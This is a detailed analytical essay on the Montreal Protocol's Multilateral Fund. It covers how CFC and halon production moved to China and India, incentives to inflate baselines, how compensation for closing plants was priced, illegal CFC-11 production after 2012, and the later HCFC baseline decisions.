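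At the same time, they limited what the delay could be used for by agreeing that the treaty's phrase "basic domestic needs" did not cover expanding the production of goods containing CFCs to supply other countries. A country could use its extra years to supply its own households with refrigerators, but not to build up an export industry. One delegation warned that the definition might make compliance difficult.

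The United States was the main obstacle to new money. At preparatory talks in Geneva in May 1990, it proposed helping developing countries through the World Bank with existing resources. European Community ministers all supported financial aid, although they disagreed about how to share the cost. On 15 June, less than two weeks before the parties met in London, the US government announced that it would back a fund. It worried that the fund would set a precedent for global warming, so the parties added a clause in UNEP's *Decision II/8* that the arrangement would not determine how they dealt with other environmental problems.

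The parties agreed in London on an interim Multilateral Fund of $160 million for 1991–93, which could rise by up to $80 million as more countries joined. Talbot reports that the extra money depended on China and India joining. An earlier proposal was for only $100 million.

| | Fund, 1991–93 | US contribution | UK contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without China and India | $160 million | $40 million | at least $9 million |
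| With both | $240 million | $60 million | $15 million |
| Revised pledges after China joined | $200 million | $50 million | $11.3 million |

So donors were willing to increase the fund by half for two countries that had made little more than 1% of the world's CFCs in 1986. Their output was too small to explain this, but their expected growth can. The sums were still small compared with the cost of switching away from CFCs. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said that her country's $40 million share would cover little of a cost that might reach $600 million.

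### The terms on which China and India joined

Both countries also wanted access to the substitutes. India feared depending on chemicals it could not make, and some Indians saw the treaty as "green imperialism", an environmental cause that served foreign companies. India objected to wording that industrialised countries would take "every practicable step" to transfer technology, because this did not guarantee any transfer. The London Amendment kept those words and added that transfers should take place under "fair and most favourable conditions". Companies kept their patents. The US chemical company DuPont was willing to consider a joint venture in India if it kept control of the technology and safety standards and received compensation.

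Developing countries instead got a way to excuse non-compliance. The amended treaty states that their ability to meet the limits will depend on whether the money and technology are provided. A government that can't comply for lack of either may notify the secretariat, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have met to consider the case. The parties also promised to review the developing countries' schedule by 1995. China and India could therefore keep some of their leverage after joining.

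On the last day in London, India's delegate said that the new text met many of her country's concerns and that she would recommend it to her government. China's delegate promised to recommend ratification. Neither country had joined yet, although Pfluger dates their signatures to the month of the meeting. UNEP lists both as non-parties there. China ratified in June 1991 with the approval of the National People's Congress. UNEP's *Annex X*, the revised list of pledges, marks China as a new party and does not include India. It raises the fund's total from $160 million to $200 million, and the $40 million increase matches the figure Gandhi gave for India's share.

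India acceded in June 1992. Pfluger says it had hesitated partly because two-thirds of its users of ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal businesses, which the government did not know how to find, let alone convert to substitutes. In his account, aid and the threat of trade sanctions outweighed these doubts.

### What the fund would pay for

The fund was to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of complying with the treaty, meaning the extra costs. A committee of seven developing and seven industrialised countries would decide on the payments. If it could not reach consensus, it would need the same kind of double majority that the parties need to bring a deadline forward.

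The parties also adopted a list of costs that could qualify for funding, including converting factories, buying patents, importing substitutes, building new plants to replace lost capacity, and closing plants early or leaving them idle. The parties foresaw that paying for closed or idle plants could reward new construction. They wrote that such payments should take account of any guidance from the committee on "appropriate cut-off dates", but did not set a date themselves. An investor planning a CFC plant in 1991 therefore knew that the fund might pay to close it, but did not know how late it could be built and still qualify.

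## The 1990s: where CFC production grew and why

Developing countries made 56,068 ODP tonnes of CFCs in 1986 and 110,080 in 1997, according to data UNEP compiled for the parties' 1999 meeting in Beijing. Their consumption rose by only 7% over the same period. Most of the extra output replaced imports from industrialised countries, and three Asian countries made nearly all of it.

CFC production in developing countries, in ODP tonnes:

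| Country | 1986 | 1996 | 1997 | Change, 1986–97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11,540 | 44,016 | 50,324 | +38,784 |
| India | 2,202 | 22,460 | 23,658 | +21,456 |
| South Korea | 1,405 | 8,621 | 9,239 | +7,834 |
| Venezuela | 4,790 | 4,413 | 5,663 | +873 |
| Mexico | 8,609 | 8,959 | 8,431 | −178 |
| North Korea | 930 | 242 | 203 | −727 |
| Brazil | 10,218 | 9,434 | 9,362 | −856 |
| Argentina | 5,574 | 2,500 | 3,200 | −2,374 |
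| South Africa | 10,800 | 0 | 0 | −10,800 |
| Total | 56,068 | 100,645 | 110,080 | +54,012 |

China, India and South Korea together added 68,074 tonnes, about a quarter more than the net rise for the whole group. South Africa, which had stopped production by 1996, accounts for most of the difference.

A bar chart in the same document gives lower totals, 44,338 tonnes for 1986 and 109,877 for 1997, because it covers only the seven producers counted as having reported for all three years. The difference exactly equals the output of South Africa and North Korea. UNEP listed South Africa with the industrialised countries in 1996 and with the developing ones in 1997. Excluding South Africa, developing countries' output grew by 143% rather than 96%.

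Industrialised countries cut their production from about 1,002,000 tonnes to 47,541 over the same years. The increase in developing countries offset less than 6% of that cut, so world production fell by 85%. Developing countries' share of world production rose from 5% to 70%.

The growth was also far smaller than in a 1989 forecast to the US Senate that world production would double. The four countries in that forecast, China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, made 83,344 tonnes in 1997, about 8% of world production in 1986. China's consumption of CFCs and halons was less than a quarter of the treaty's ceiling for a country of its size.

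### The years between

UNEP's tables give no figures for the years between 1986 and 1996, but Zhao and Ortolano describe what happened in China during that period. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Chinese producers could not keep up with demand. Imports met 40% of the country's CFC consumption in 1991 and grew in 1992 and 1993. Domestic production of ozone-depleting chemicals rose in 1994 and 1995, and net imports fell. By 1997 imports met only 5% of CFC consumption.

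Much of the growth in China's CFC production seems to have come in 1994 and 1995. Several things could explain that timing. The Chinese economy was growing by about 12% a year, producers in industrialised countries were about to close, and the base period for developing countries' allowances began in 1995.

People following the treaty at the time could easily have missed the growth. India Environment Portal's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons* reported falling CFC use in Brazil, Chile, the Philippines, Venezuela and Yugoslavia, but its totals left out China and India, which had only just joined and had not yet reported data. China has reported every year since 1993.

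### Home demand, imports and exports

Since consumption is production plus imports minus exports,

rise in production = rise in consumption + fall in net imports

where net imports are imports minus exports, and are negative for a country that exports more than it imports. Applied to UNEP's figures for 1986 and 1997, in ODP tonnes, this gives:

| | Rise in production | Rise in consumption | Fall in net imports |
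|---|---|---|---|
| China | 38,784 | 21,839 | 16,945 |
| India | 21,456 | 4,501 | 16,955 |
| South Korea | 7,834 | 692 | 7,142 |
| All developing countries | 54,012 | 8,885 | 45,127 |

In South Korea, the simplest case, new CFC production replaced imports. In 1986 the country made only a sixth of the CFCs it used, and in 1997 it made all of them, while its consumption hardly changed.

In China, growing consumption explains 56% of the increase in production, and the replacement of imports explains the rest. Zhao and Ortolano note that the industries making household refrigerators, foams and fire-fighting equipment were among the country's fastest-growing. Demand also grew quickly in Asian countries that had no CFC producers to protect. The combined consumption of Indonesia, Iran, Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines rose from 7,992 tonnes in 1986 to 22,336 in 1997, much faster than China's.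 This makes ordinary economic growth a believable explanation for China's rising consumption too.

India developed the large CFC industry that people had expected during the talks over the fund, but its growth came mainly from exports. In 1997 India made 23,658 tonnes and consumed 6,703, so 72% of its output went abroad. Its reported consumption grew by about 11% a year between 1986 and 1997, far more slowly than expected.

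Those customers were looking for new suppliers. Industrialised countries' CFC exports, including those to each other, fell from 195,891 tonnes in 1986 to 50,650 in 1997, while developing countries' exports rose from 4,389 to 36,148. According to Zhao and Ortolano, China sold mainly to South-East Asia, and its exports of CFCs and halons increased after the industrialised countries' phase-outs. Mexico's plants also came to depend on foreign buyers, because the country's own consumption fell by more than half while its production barely changed.

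Indian and Chinese producers faced competition in this market. Plants in the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and Greece made 33,498 tonnes of CFCs in 1997, while the whole European Community consumed only 9,152. Much of the rest presumably went to developing countries under the treaty's allowance for their basic domestic needs.

The parties' 1989 restriction on export industries covered refrigerators and other goods containing CFCs, not the chemicals themselves, so it did little to limit a CFC exporter like India.

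Across developing countries, 84% of the rise in CFC production replaced imports from industrialised countries. The share drops to about two-thirds without South Africa, whose consumption collapsed. Missing data also affect this share. Nigeria, for example, consumed 4,866 tonnes in 1997 but has no figure for 1986, so all of its consumption counts as growth.

Industrialised countries also supplied much of the raw material. Manufacturers make CFC-11 and CFC-12 from carbon tetrachloride, which also destroys ozone. Developing countries' imports of it rose from 26,923 ODP tonnes in 1989 to 96,803 in 1997, when industrialised countries exported 99,599. Developing countries reported consuming 8,569 ODP tonnes in 1997, but that figure excludes carbon tetrachloride used as raw material. Most of the imports must therefore have gone into making other chemicals, probably mainly CFCs. The limits also exclude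 raw material, so industrialised countries could close their own CFC plants and still sell carbon tetrachloride to the new ones.

### Halons

Growth in the production of halons, related chemicals used to fight fires, was even more concentrated. China's production rose from 11,200 ODP tonnes in 1986 to 40,269 in 1996 and 45,196 in 1997, when it made 90% of the world's total. South Korea's rose from zero to 3,950 tonnes and India's from zero to 321. Industrialised countries, which had phased out halons in 1994, cut their production from 186,168 tonnes to 909.

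China's halon consumption roughly doubled, to 35,731 tonnes. Its halon production grew even faster, taking the country from net imports of about 6,100 tonnes in 1986 to net exports of about 9,500 tonnes in 1997.

These weighted figures are larger than the physical tonnage because China mostly made halon-1211, and each tonne counts as three ODP tonnes. If all the output was halon-1211, Chinese factories made about 15,000 tonnes in 1997. But the weighted figures measure potential damage to the ozone layer, and by that measure China's halons could do almost as much damage as its CFCs.

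### Did producers inflate their baselines?

If producers expanded on a large scale to earn larger allowances, output should have grown unusually fast in the base years, 1995–97.

Growth in CFC production did not speed up in China, India or South Korea in 1997, the last year that counted toward their limits. China's production rose by 14.3%, exactly its average annual rate over the previous ten years. India's growth slowed from an average of 26% a year to 5%, and South Korea's from 20% to 7%. These figures don't rule out a jump in 1995 or 1996, which a ten-year average would hide.

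The incentive to build up a baseline also differed between countries. South Korea consumed about 0.29 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person in 1997, just under the 0.3 limit for keeping its developing-country terms. It could have added only about 550 tonnes before reaching that limit, so inflating its consumption would have been risky. India had plenty of room under the limit, but it exported most of its output, and the parties did not adopt a baseline that counted exports until September 1997. Indian production had already reached 22,460 tonnes in 1996. China had both the room and a large home market, so if any country built up its baseline on purpose, China is the most likely candidate.

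Latin American producers are a useful comparison because they also had working plants and were well below the limit. Brazil and Mexico both made slightly less in 1997 than in 1996. Argentina and Venezuela each made 28% more, but their combined increase was less than 2,000 tonnes. Total CFC consumption in the developing countries that UNEP could compare fell by about 1% between the two years.

The best evidence for baseline-building is that production fell in 1998, between the base years and the freeze, when a country that had inflated its baseline had a reason to cut back. According to UNEP (2000), the seven main developing-country producers cut their CFC output by 8%, from 109,481 tonnes to 100,787. Halon output fell by 39%, from 49,467 tonnes to 30,182.

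Both declines have other good explanations. China began a sector-wide programme to reduce halons in 1998, with money from the Multilateral Fund, and Zhao and Ortolano report that production and consumption fell as a result. The Asian financial crisis probably reduced demand for CFCs. China also had to cut its CFC production before or soon after the freeze, whatever its motive for expanding, because its baseline was its average output over three years of rapid growth. If it made no more in 1995 than in 1996, its baseline was at most about 46,100 tonnes, 8% below its 1997 output.

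### China's missed targets

China set voluntary targets in a national plan that its cabinet approved in January 1993. In 1996, its production of all ozone-depleting substances, not only CFCs, was 94% above target, and its consumption was 65% above target. The larger overshoot in production is consistent with factories replacing imports and starting to export, as well as meeting new demand at home.

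Zhao and Ortolano's account of the overshoot points more towards weak control than deliberate policy, although China did promise restraint and then build up its allowances. Chinese agencies had issued about 30 policies and regulations on these chemicals, but most were circulars, the lowest level of Chinese regulation. The circulars were often vague, generally carried no penalties and mostly exempted existing enterprises. The local environmental bureaus that normally enforce such rules had no formal role until 1997. The national environment agency did not require them to use environmental impact assessments to stop new plants that would make or use the chemicals.

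More than 1,000 small foam manufacturers received no money from the fund, and many had not heard of the fund or the requirement to reduce CFCs. Their growing demand can hardly have been a response to a future limit. Chinese officials also pushed to phase out the chemicals well before the treaty's deadlines, partly because they feared that donors would lose interest and stop paying, although the ministries that supervised the factories had different interests.

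Demand and trade can explain most of the growth in production without baseline-building, but some people may still have planned around the base years. A local official may have approved a plant with the allowance in mind, or a producer may have delayed closing one, and neither decision would be visible in a national total. Investment papers that mention the base years, or plants that ran at a loss only from 1995 to 1997, would be much stronger evidence of such planning than the production figures.

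### How reliable the reports were

Before 1997, China's industrial ministries collected the data from their own sectors and passed it to the environment agency, often late and with errors. Zhao and Ortolano write that the ministries had an incentive to overstate consumption, because higher figures could qualify them for more money from the fund. Higher figures would also have raised the country's baseline. The agency had no independent way to check the numbers, so at least the first two of the three base years depended on reports from ministries that could gain by exaggerating.

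In 1997, local bureaus began to inspect enterprises and submit their own data. China's reported CFC consumption rose by 8% that year, from 47,089 tonnes to 51,076. The rise does not rule out heavy exaggeration by the ministries in earlier figures. The bureaus also reached small firms that the ministries had missed, and counting those firms could have offset any reduction from better checks. Zhao and Ortolano document the incentive to over-report but do not estimate its effect on the figures.

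The figures for 1986 have a different weakness. The treaty let countries submit their best estimates where they had no data, and neither China nor India was a party at the time. India reported 2,202 tonnes for both production and consumption in 1986. It may have had no net trade in CFCs that year, or officials may have had only one number to work with.

Trade records are also inconsistent. In 1997, reported CFC exports exceeded reported imports by about 7,600 to 13,400 ODP tonnes, depending on the UNEP table used. Some importers had not reported, and smuggling could explain part of the gap. Errors of this size matter for individual importing countries but are too small to change the finding that production moved to Asia.

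### Stockpiles

Some of what countries reported as consumption went into warehouses, and Russia's figures allow a rough estimate of how much it stored before its plants closed. Russia consumed 10,986 ODP tonnes of CFCs in 1997. UNEP put its consumption in 2000 at 76% below the 1986 level of 100,352 tonnes, or about 24,000 tonnes. If Russian users needed as much in 2000 as in 1997, some 13,000 tonnes went into storage, a little more than a year's supply. Halon consumption also more than doubled, from 713 tonnes to about 1,700. By October 2002, Russia had still not reported its 2001 figures, so the secretariat could not check what had happened to the stocks.

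Older stocks sometimes become visible when their owners sell them abroad. Neither Estonia nor Singapore made CFCs, but Estonia exported 442 tonnes more than it imported in 1996, and Singapore's exports exceeded its imports by 179 tonnes in 1997. Both must have been selling CFCs they had acquired earlier.

American stocks are harder to trace. The United States consumed 305,964 tonnes in 1986 but only 1,897 in 1996, the first year of its ban, although many older cars and refrigerators still needed CFC-12. Their owners could use recycled gas, and in 1997 the country imported 302 tonnes of it. They could also use gas that American companies had produced or bought before the ban. That older gas had been counted as consumption in earlier years, so the figures for 1996 and later do not show how much remained in storage.

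## 1995 to 2010: what it cost to close the plants

From 1990 the Multilateral Fund could pay to close CFC plants early, but it had no set price for doing so. It did not agree prices with the two largest producers until 1999, when it settled on $150 million for China and $82 million for India, each spread over ten years. By 1997 the two countries' combined CFC output had already reached more than five times its 1986 level.

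### Pricing a closure

The fund pays a country's incremental costs. Zhao and Ortolano define these as the cost of a phase-out activity minus what it would have cost to provide the same service with ozone-depleting chemicals. For a refrigerator factory, this is mainly the price of new equipment and dearer chemicals. A CFC plant that closes provides no service afterwards, so the main cost is the profit its owner gives up. In simplified form:

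compensation = profit per tonne × tonnes no longer produced + cost of closing − value of reusable equipment

The hardest term to settle is the number of tonnes, because it depends on how long the plant would otherwise have run. Take a plant that earns $300 a tonne, could last another 20 years and closes in mid-1999. Ignoring interest and closing costs, three assumptions give very different prices for each tonne of yearly output:

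| What the owner would have produced otherwise | Tonnes lost | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Full output until the plant wears out | 20 | $6,000 |
| Full output until the treaty's ban in 2010 | 10.5 | $3,150 |
| Only what the treaty allows before the ban | 6.95 | $2,085 |

An owner who would have followed the treaty's schedule anyway loses no output under a deal that winds the plant down on the same schedule. Donors could hardly make that argument, since they had set up the fund to pay for compliance with the treaty. But they had good reason to resist paying for the years after 2010, when production would be illegal.

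An owner also knows a plant's age, capacity and costs better than the fund does, and gains by overstating the plant's profits and remaining life. Independent technical audits reduce this problem. The fund's secretariat commissioned audits of the CFC plants in China and India, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999).

The fund reduced its grants to companies that exported to industrialised countries. It paid the full grant if these exports were at most 10% of production, and nothing if they were above 70%. Between those limits, it cut the grant by the export share minus ten percentage points, so a firm that exported 40% of its output to industrialised countries lost 30% of its grant. The committee wrote the rule for factory conversions, and it would have made little difference to CFC producers anyway. Industrialised countries had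 banned most CFC use by 1996, so Indian and Chinese producers sold mainly to other developing countries, and the formula did not count those sales.

### The cut-off date of July 1995

The parties had let the fund's Executive Committee choose a date after which new plants would not qualify for money. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995) records the committee's decision not to consider any project to convert ozone-depleting capacity installed after 28 July 1995. The committee gave "technological advances" as its reason, presumably because companies could by then build new factories that did not use CFCs.

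That day was the last of the committee's seventeenth meeting, so investors who learned of the rule could not rush to finish a plant in time, as they might have if the committee had announced a future date. From then on, nobody had a reason to install new capacity in the hope of a grant.

But the rule came eight years after governments signed the treaty and five years after they created the fund. Capacity installed in the meantime still qualified, and much of China's growth in CFC production seems to have come in 1994 and 1995. Pfluger counted twelve CFC factories in China in 1989. When China began closing them a decade later, it had 37 producers, according to *China*, a news item from the International Institute of Refrigeration. The two counts may use different definitions, but a difference this large suggests that many of the plants were new.

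The cut-off also did not stop companies from producing more at existing plants, and output in China and India still rose in 1997. A company could also build a new CFC plant after July 1995 if it expected sales alone to cover the cost.

It was also unclear how far the rule applied to CFC producers. The rule referred to projects that converted capacity, and in November 1995 the committee still had no guidelines for the production sector. The committee put them on the agenda for its next meeting.

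### A slow subgroup with interested members

Three years later the guidelines were still unfinished. The committee had given the work to a subgroup on production. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Tenth Meeting of the Parties* (1998) recounts that the subgroup met four times between September 1997 and November 1998 to discuss how to assess compensation for closures. China and India sat on it throughout. In 1999, when the subgroup drafted the two agreements, its members were Brazil, China, India, Canada, Italy and the United States. The first three were the largest CFC producers in the developing world, but they could not set the price alone because the committee's voting rules also required support from the industrialised countries.

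The delay probably kept plants open. An owner who closed in 1996 would have given up several years of sales without knowing how much the fund would pay, or whether it would pay anything for a plant that had already shut.

The committee moved faster on halons. In November 1997 it approved $62 million in principle to end their production and use in China. That was about $1,400 per ODP tonne of China's 1997 output, less than half the later price for CFCs. But the ODP weighting makes the halon deal look cheaper, since the fund paid about $4,100 per physical tonne.

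### The deals with China and India

The committee approved the $150 million Chinese CFC agreement at its meeting of 24–26 March 1999, about three months before the freeze on developing countries' production. The money covered the phased closure of China's entire CFC production capacity.

India's negotiations took longer. *To fix the hole* (2000), a report in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, describes four years of debate. India asked for $250 million, and the World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million. Donors would not go above $59 million even after India had lowered its demand to $101 million. The two sides settled on $82 million.

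The final figure was close to $80 million, the midpoint of the last two positions, as one would expect from negotiators with roughly equal bargaining power. It was less than half of the World Bank's estimate. Down To Earth places this last exchange at the committee's Beijing meeting in November 1999, but UNEP's report shows that the committee approved an agreement already reached on 1 October.

India had leverage from its exports as well as from its own consumption, which was small. It exported almost three-quarters of its CFCs, mostly, it seems, to other developing countries, where donors were paying factories to stop using them. Continued exports would have kept CFCs cheap there and weakened the incentive to switch. India could also have told the treaty secretariat that it lacked the money to comply, which would have delayed any action against it. But after July 1999 India could not legally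 increase its output, which limited the damage it could threaten to do to the ozone layer.

The price per tonne depends on which year's output one uses:

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Total payment | $150 million | $82 million |
| CFC output in 1997 | 50,324 tonnes | 23,658 tonnes |
| Payment per tonne of 1997 output | $2,980 | $3,470 |
| CFC output in 1999 | about 45,000 tonnes | at most 22,588 tonnes |
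| Payment per tonne of 1999 output | about $3,300 | at least $3,630 |

India therefore got roughly 10–16% more per tonne than China. Analysts quoted by Down To Earth considered this a gain for India, but India may also have given up more. UNEP says India's agreement covers the closure of CFC production "and eventually HCFC production capacity", but mentions only CFCs for China. An Indian government statement, reported in edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*, likewise described the sum as the total India could get from the fund for ending production of ozone-depleting substances.

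Closing CFC plants cost less per tonne than converting the factories that used CFCs. In 1999, the committee approved foam projects at an average of about $7,500 per ODP tonne and refrigeration projects at about $12,200. Donors had to pay for both closures and conversions, because closing the plants without helping their customers would have led to shortages and smuggling. India received $47 million for conversion projects over the three years before its closure deal, according to *Funds for Ozone Depleting Substances* (2000), a government answer in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament.

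### Annual ceilings and payment by results

The fund could not have paid the $232 million at once. In November 1999 it had less than $20 million available, and donors owed it $124 million in arrears from earlier years. Paying in instalments solved this problem and gave the fund a way to enforce the deals.

India was to receive $12 million at the start, $22 million over the next two years and then $6 million a year from 2002 to 2009, so more than half of the money was due after 2001. At 10% interest, the payments were together worth about $58 million in 1999. In return, India accepted a production ceiling for each year. The World Bank's *India* (2001), the project document, lists annual quotas, a verification process and an independent audit.

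Suppose Indian producers exceeded a ceiling by 1,000 tonnes and sold the extra at $1,100 a tonne, about the price of CFC-11 in 1987. They would take in $1.1 million and put that year's $6 million payment at risk. The incentive to comply was weaker for an individual company, because four firms shared the money (SRF, Navin Fluorine, Gujarat Fluorochemicals and Chemplast). If they shared it equally, a firm that cheated alone would risk only $1.5 million of its own, and the other three would lose the rest. Those three had good reason to watch it, and so did the government.

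Earlier World Bank projects in China had paid companies one at a time. This was slow and expensive, and it gave the government no control over the national total, as the World Bank (2014) later acknowledged. One company could take money to stop while another expanded to serve the first company's customers. The new agreements covered the whole industry, so a plant could grow only by taking part of another plant's share.

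China divided its ceiling into production quotas, which it reduced each year. A producer could sell its quota to a competitor or to the government. Companies also bid for the fund's money. In the halon industry, each producer named a price per kilogram for closing all or part of a production line. The environment agency accepted the lowest offers until the year's money ran out, and paid each winner its asking price.

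Each winner in the auction received its own bid, so companies had a reason to bid above their true costs. A plant that could close for $1 a kilogram would ask for nearly $2 if it expected other bids up to $2 to succeed. Zhao and Ortolano's argument that competition pushed companies to bid close to their true costs is therefore only partly right. Still, the auction tended to close the plants that were cheapest to close, and the government did not need to know every plant's accounts. Zhao and Ortolano report that projects under the new approach finished on time, while those under the old one were typically late.

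### How quickly production ended

In 1999 China's CFC production was slightly below its freeze level, and its consumption was about 17% below. The International Institute of Refrigeration reports that production later fell to nearly 30,000 tonnes, which is more than the treaty allowed once the 50% cut took effect in 2005. If China kept to the schedule, as the World Bank reports, the figure is from before 2005, when the limit was still about 46,000 tonnes, and China was cutting production faster than the treaty required.

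On 1 July 2007 China closed five of its last six CFC plants, two and a half years before the treaty's deadline. UNEP's *China Closes Ozone Depleting Chemical Plants* (2007) reports that production of about 550 tonnes a year continued for asthma inhalers, but the World Bank counts all six plants as closed. China had already shut 31 other CFC and halon factories with the fund's support. Inspectors verified the dismantling of old equipment that used the chemicals.

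UNEP's announcement also dates China's peak output to 1998, at 55,000 tonnes. If so, production kept growing after the base years, which is evidence against the idea that China had inflated its output only for the baseline. But that growth would also be consistent with companies stocking up before the freeze, or producing more while the subgroup discussed compensation. The figure is hard to reconcile with data governments reported at the time, which show the seven main developing-country producers cutting their combined output by 8% in 1998. If both are right, the other six must have cut theirs by more than a fifth. Part of the difference may come from counting physical rather than ODP tonnes.

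India ended CFC production and consumption on 1 August 2008, almost 17 months early, according to Garima.

Smaller producers made their own agreements. At a meeting in November 2002, the committee approved a project to end all CFC production in Argentina, which had made 3,200 tonnes in 1997. UNEP's *$573 million in funding agreed for cutting developing country CFCs by 50%* (2002) does not give the project's cost. The committee spent $82 million on new projects at that meeting, but this covered several countries and chemicals.

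### Did growth pay?

Countries that had expanded had more production to sell. At a uniform price of $3,000 per tonne of yearly output, roughly what China got, closing each country's plants would have been worth:

| | At 1986 output | At 1997 output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $35 million | $151 million | +$116 million |
| India | $7 million | $71 million | +$64 million |
| Mexico | $26 million | $25 million | −$1 million |
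| Brazil | $31 million | $28 million | −$3 million |
| Argentina | $17 million | $10 million | −$7 million |

These figures are illustrations, not the sums the countries received, but they show that pricing by recent output pays more to countries that expanded production and less to those that cut it. Argentina had cut its production by more than two-fifths since 1986, so it had less left to close. By the same arithmetic, about $190 million of the $232 million promised to China and India was for output they had added since 1986.

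It is harder to say whether the payments exceeded what the producers had spent. Spread over ten years, $3,000 per tonne comes to $300 a year, about 27% of the 1987 price of a tonne of CFC-11. That would be a healthy profit margin for a bulk chemical. The producers could also keep selling under the falling ceilings, and the World Bank lists growing profitability as a feature of China's ozone-depleting industries in this period.

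Suppose an investor built a Chinese plant in 1994 already knowing the terms of the later deal. Ten yearly payments of $300 per tonne, starting in 1999, would have been worth about $1,260 per tonne in 1994 at 10% interest. If the plant cost less than that per tonne of yearly capacity, the compensation alone would have covered it, and the investor would also have had five years of unrestricted sales.

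No investor in 1994 could have known this. The fund had not set a price or guidelines by then, and India's experience shows how far an expected payment could fall. In China the money went to the lowest bidders, so an expensive new plant might have received little. Domestic demand and the loss of foreign suppliers were much stronger reasons to build. The payments probably rewarded growth that would mostly have happened anyway.

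Donors may still have got a bargain, depending on what China would have done without the money. If it had kept making 50,000 tonnes a year until 2010, it would have produced about 525,000 tonnes from mid-1999, compared with the roughly 320,000 the treaty's schedule allowed. Donors would then have paid roughly $730 for each tonne avoided by 2010, and less if the plants would otherwise have kept running after that.

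If China would have met the treaty's limits without help, donors got much less for their money. Closing the plants in mid-2007 rather than at the end of 2009 avoided only about 16,000 tonnes of production, at a price of more than $9,000 a tonne. Counting the faster cuts before 2005 lowers the price, since producing 30,000 tonnes in a single year was also about 16,000 tonnes below the limit.

In 1996 China said it would meet its obligations provided it received enough money and technology. It also missed its own targets that year by a wide margin. China was therefore unlikely to have complied fully without payment, and the lower cost estimate is probably closer to the truth.

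Donors could have paid less by setting an earlier cut-off date. If they had announced in 1990 that the fund would not pay to close any plant built after that, investors would have known before most of the growth took place. But China and India had not yet joined, and the prospect of money was their main reason to do so. If companies had built the plants anyway, the two governments would later have had to close dozens of them without compensation or let them run.

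### Illegal CFC-11 after 2012

Some years after the closures, new factories were making CFC-11 again. Scientists reported in *Nature* in May 2018 that its concentration in the atmosphere had fallen only half as fast since 2013 as in the decade before. In *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*, Feng puts the extra emissions at almost 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000. That is nearly a quarter of China's CFC output at its peak.

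The Montreal Protocol's technical panel concluded that unreported new production was the most likely cause of the increase in CFC-11 emissions. Old insulating foam also releases CFC-11 slowly, but the panel doubted that it could explain the increase. People would have had to scrap 13 million large refrigerators every year to release that much. Atmospheric scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

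The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British non-profit, found companies in China using CFC-11 to make rigid foam. It estimated that Chinese producers made between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 to 2017. Chinese officials told the agency they could not confirm the estimate. By August 2018, the officials had investigated 19 foam manufacturers and one business cluster. They had found one firm using CFC-11, and six cases were still open. They had also found two illegal CFC-11 producers, in Henan and Liaoning provinces, and confiscated chemicals and raw materials.

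Stricter energy standards for buildings were increasing demand for insulation. The main legal substitute for CFC-11 was HCFC-141b, whose supply China was already restricting under the treaty. Some manufacturers told the *New York Times* that they had bought illegal CFC-11 because HCFC-141b was scarce and its price was rising.

The fund had paid to close production lines, but the skills needed to make CFCs remained, as did legal supplies of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. In *Future Needs in Ozone Layer Protection*, Miller and Batchelor (2009) had warned that letting companies keep making ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material created opportunities to trade them illegally and to use them in industries that were supposed to have given them up. They valued the illegal trade in ozone-depleting substances in 2007 at $28–56 million for about 6,900–13,700 ODP tonnes, or roughly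 $4,100 a tonne. At that price, selling one tonne illegally brought in more than the fund had paid China to permanently give up making one tonne a year.

In September 2018, a Chinese vice-minister announced inspections to stop the illegal production and use of CFC-11 (Hou, 2019, *China phases out 280,000 metric tons of ozone-depleting substances*). By February 2021, researchers had found that the crackdown on producers and buyers was working (Carbon News, 2021, *China's crackdown on illegal CFC gases is working*). Illegal production had gone on for about five years before atmospheric measurements exposed it, and the checks on the old plants had not been designed to find new ones.

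## 2001 to 2026: the same problem with HCFCs and HFCs

Many users of CFCs switched to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do much less damage to the ozone layer. The most common, HCFC-22, has an ozone-depleting potential of 0.055, about a twentieth of CFC-11's. The treaty at first treated HCFCs leniently. Developing countries had to freeze their consumption at its 2015 level from 2016, but did not have to cut it further until the phase-out in 2040. A country that consumed one extra tonne in 2015 would therefore have gained 24 tonnes of later allowance. Under the CFC rules, three extra tonnes of consumption had gained a country about seven tonnes of later allowance.

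According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007), observers noticed in 2001 that HCFC production in China and India was following the same path as CFCs. Developing countries strongly opposed the first suggestions of a faster phase-out.

### Earlier base years

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) estimated that by 2007 China could make 368,000 tonnes of HCFCs a year, as much as double its reported production. EIA's *An Early Freeze to Stop the Warming* (2007) warned that countries might inflate their output, or their reports of it, as a base year approached. It recommended a 2007 baseline and a freeze in 2008. Most of 2007 was already over, so producers could have done little to raise that baseline.

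As a precedent, EIA showed a chart of one unnamed developing country whose CFC consumption rose just before and during 1995–97. The country used less than 2,500 ODP tonnes a year, so the chart is weak evidence about large producers.

When the parties met in Montreal in September 2007, the United States proposed 2008–09 as the base years, and many developing countries wanted 2009–10 or later. They settled on the later years in exchange for deeper cuts. China, the largest producer and until then the main opponent of a faster phase-out, obtained commitments on funding and on access to substitutes. EFCTC, a European industry group, set the old and new schedules for developing countries side by side:

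| | Before the 2007 decision | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2015 | Average of 2009–10 |
| Freeze | 2016 | 2013 |
| 10% cut | – | 2015 |
| 35% cut | – | 2020 |
| 67.5% cut | – | 2025 |
| Phase-out | 2040 | 2030, with an average of 2.5% a year for servicing equipment until 2040 |

This made a larger baseline much less valuable. Producing one extra tonne in each of 2009 and 2010 earned 11.6 tonnes of later allowance. That is 5.8 tonnes of allowance for each extra tonne produced, down from 24 but still more than twice the figure for CFCs.

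The new base period began fifteen months after the decision, which left little time to plan and build a chemical plant. But producers could raise output without building anything if they had idle equipment, and China had a lot of it.

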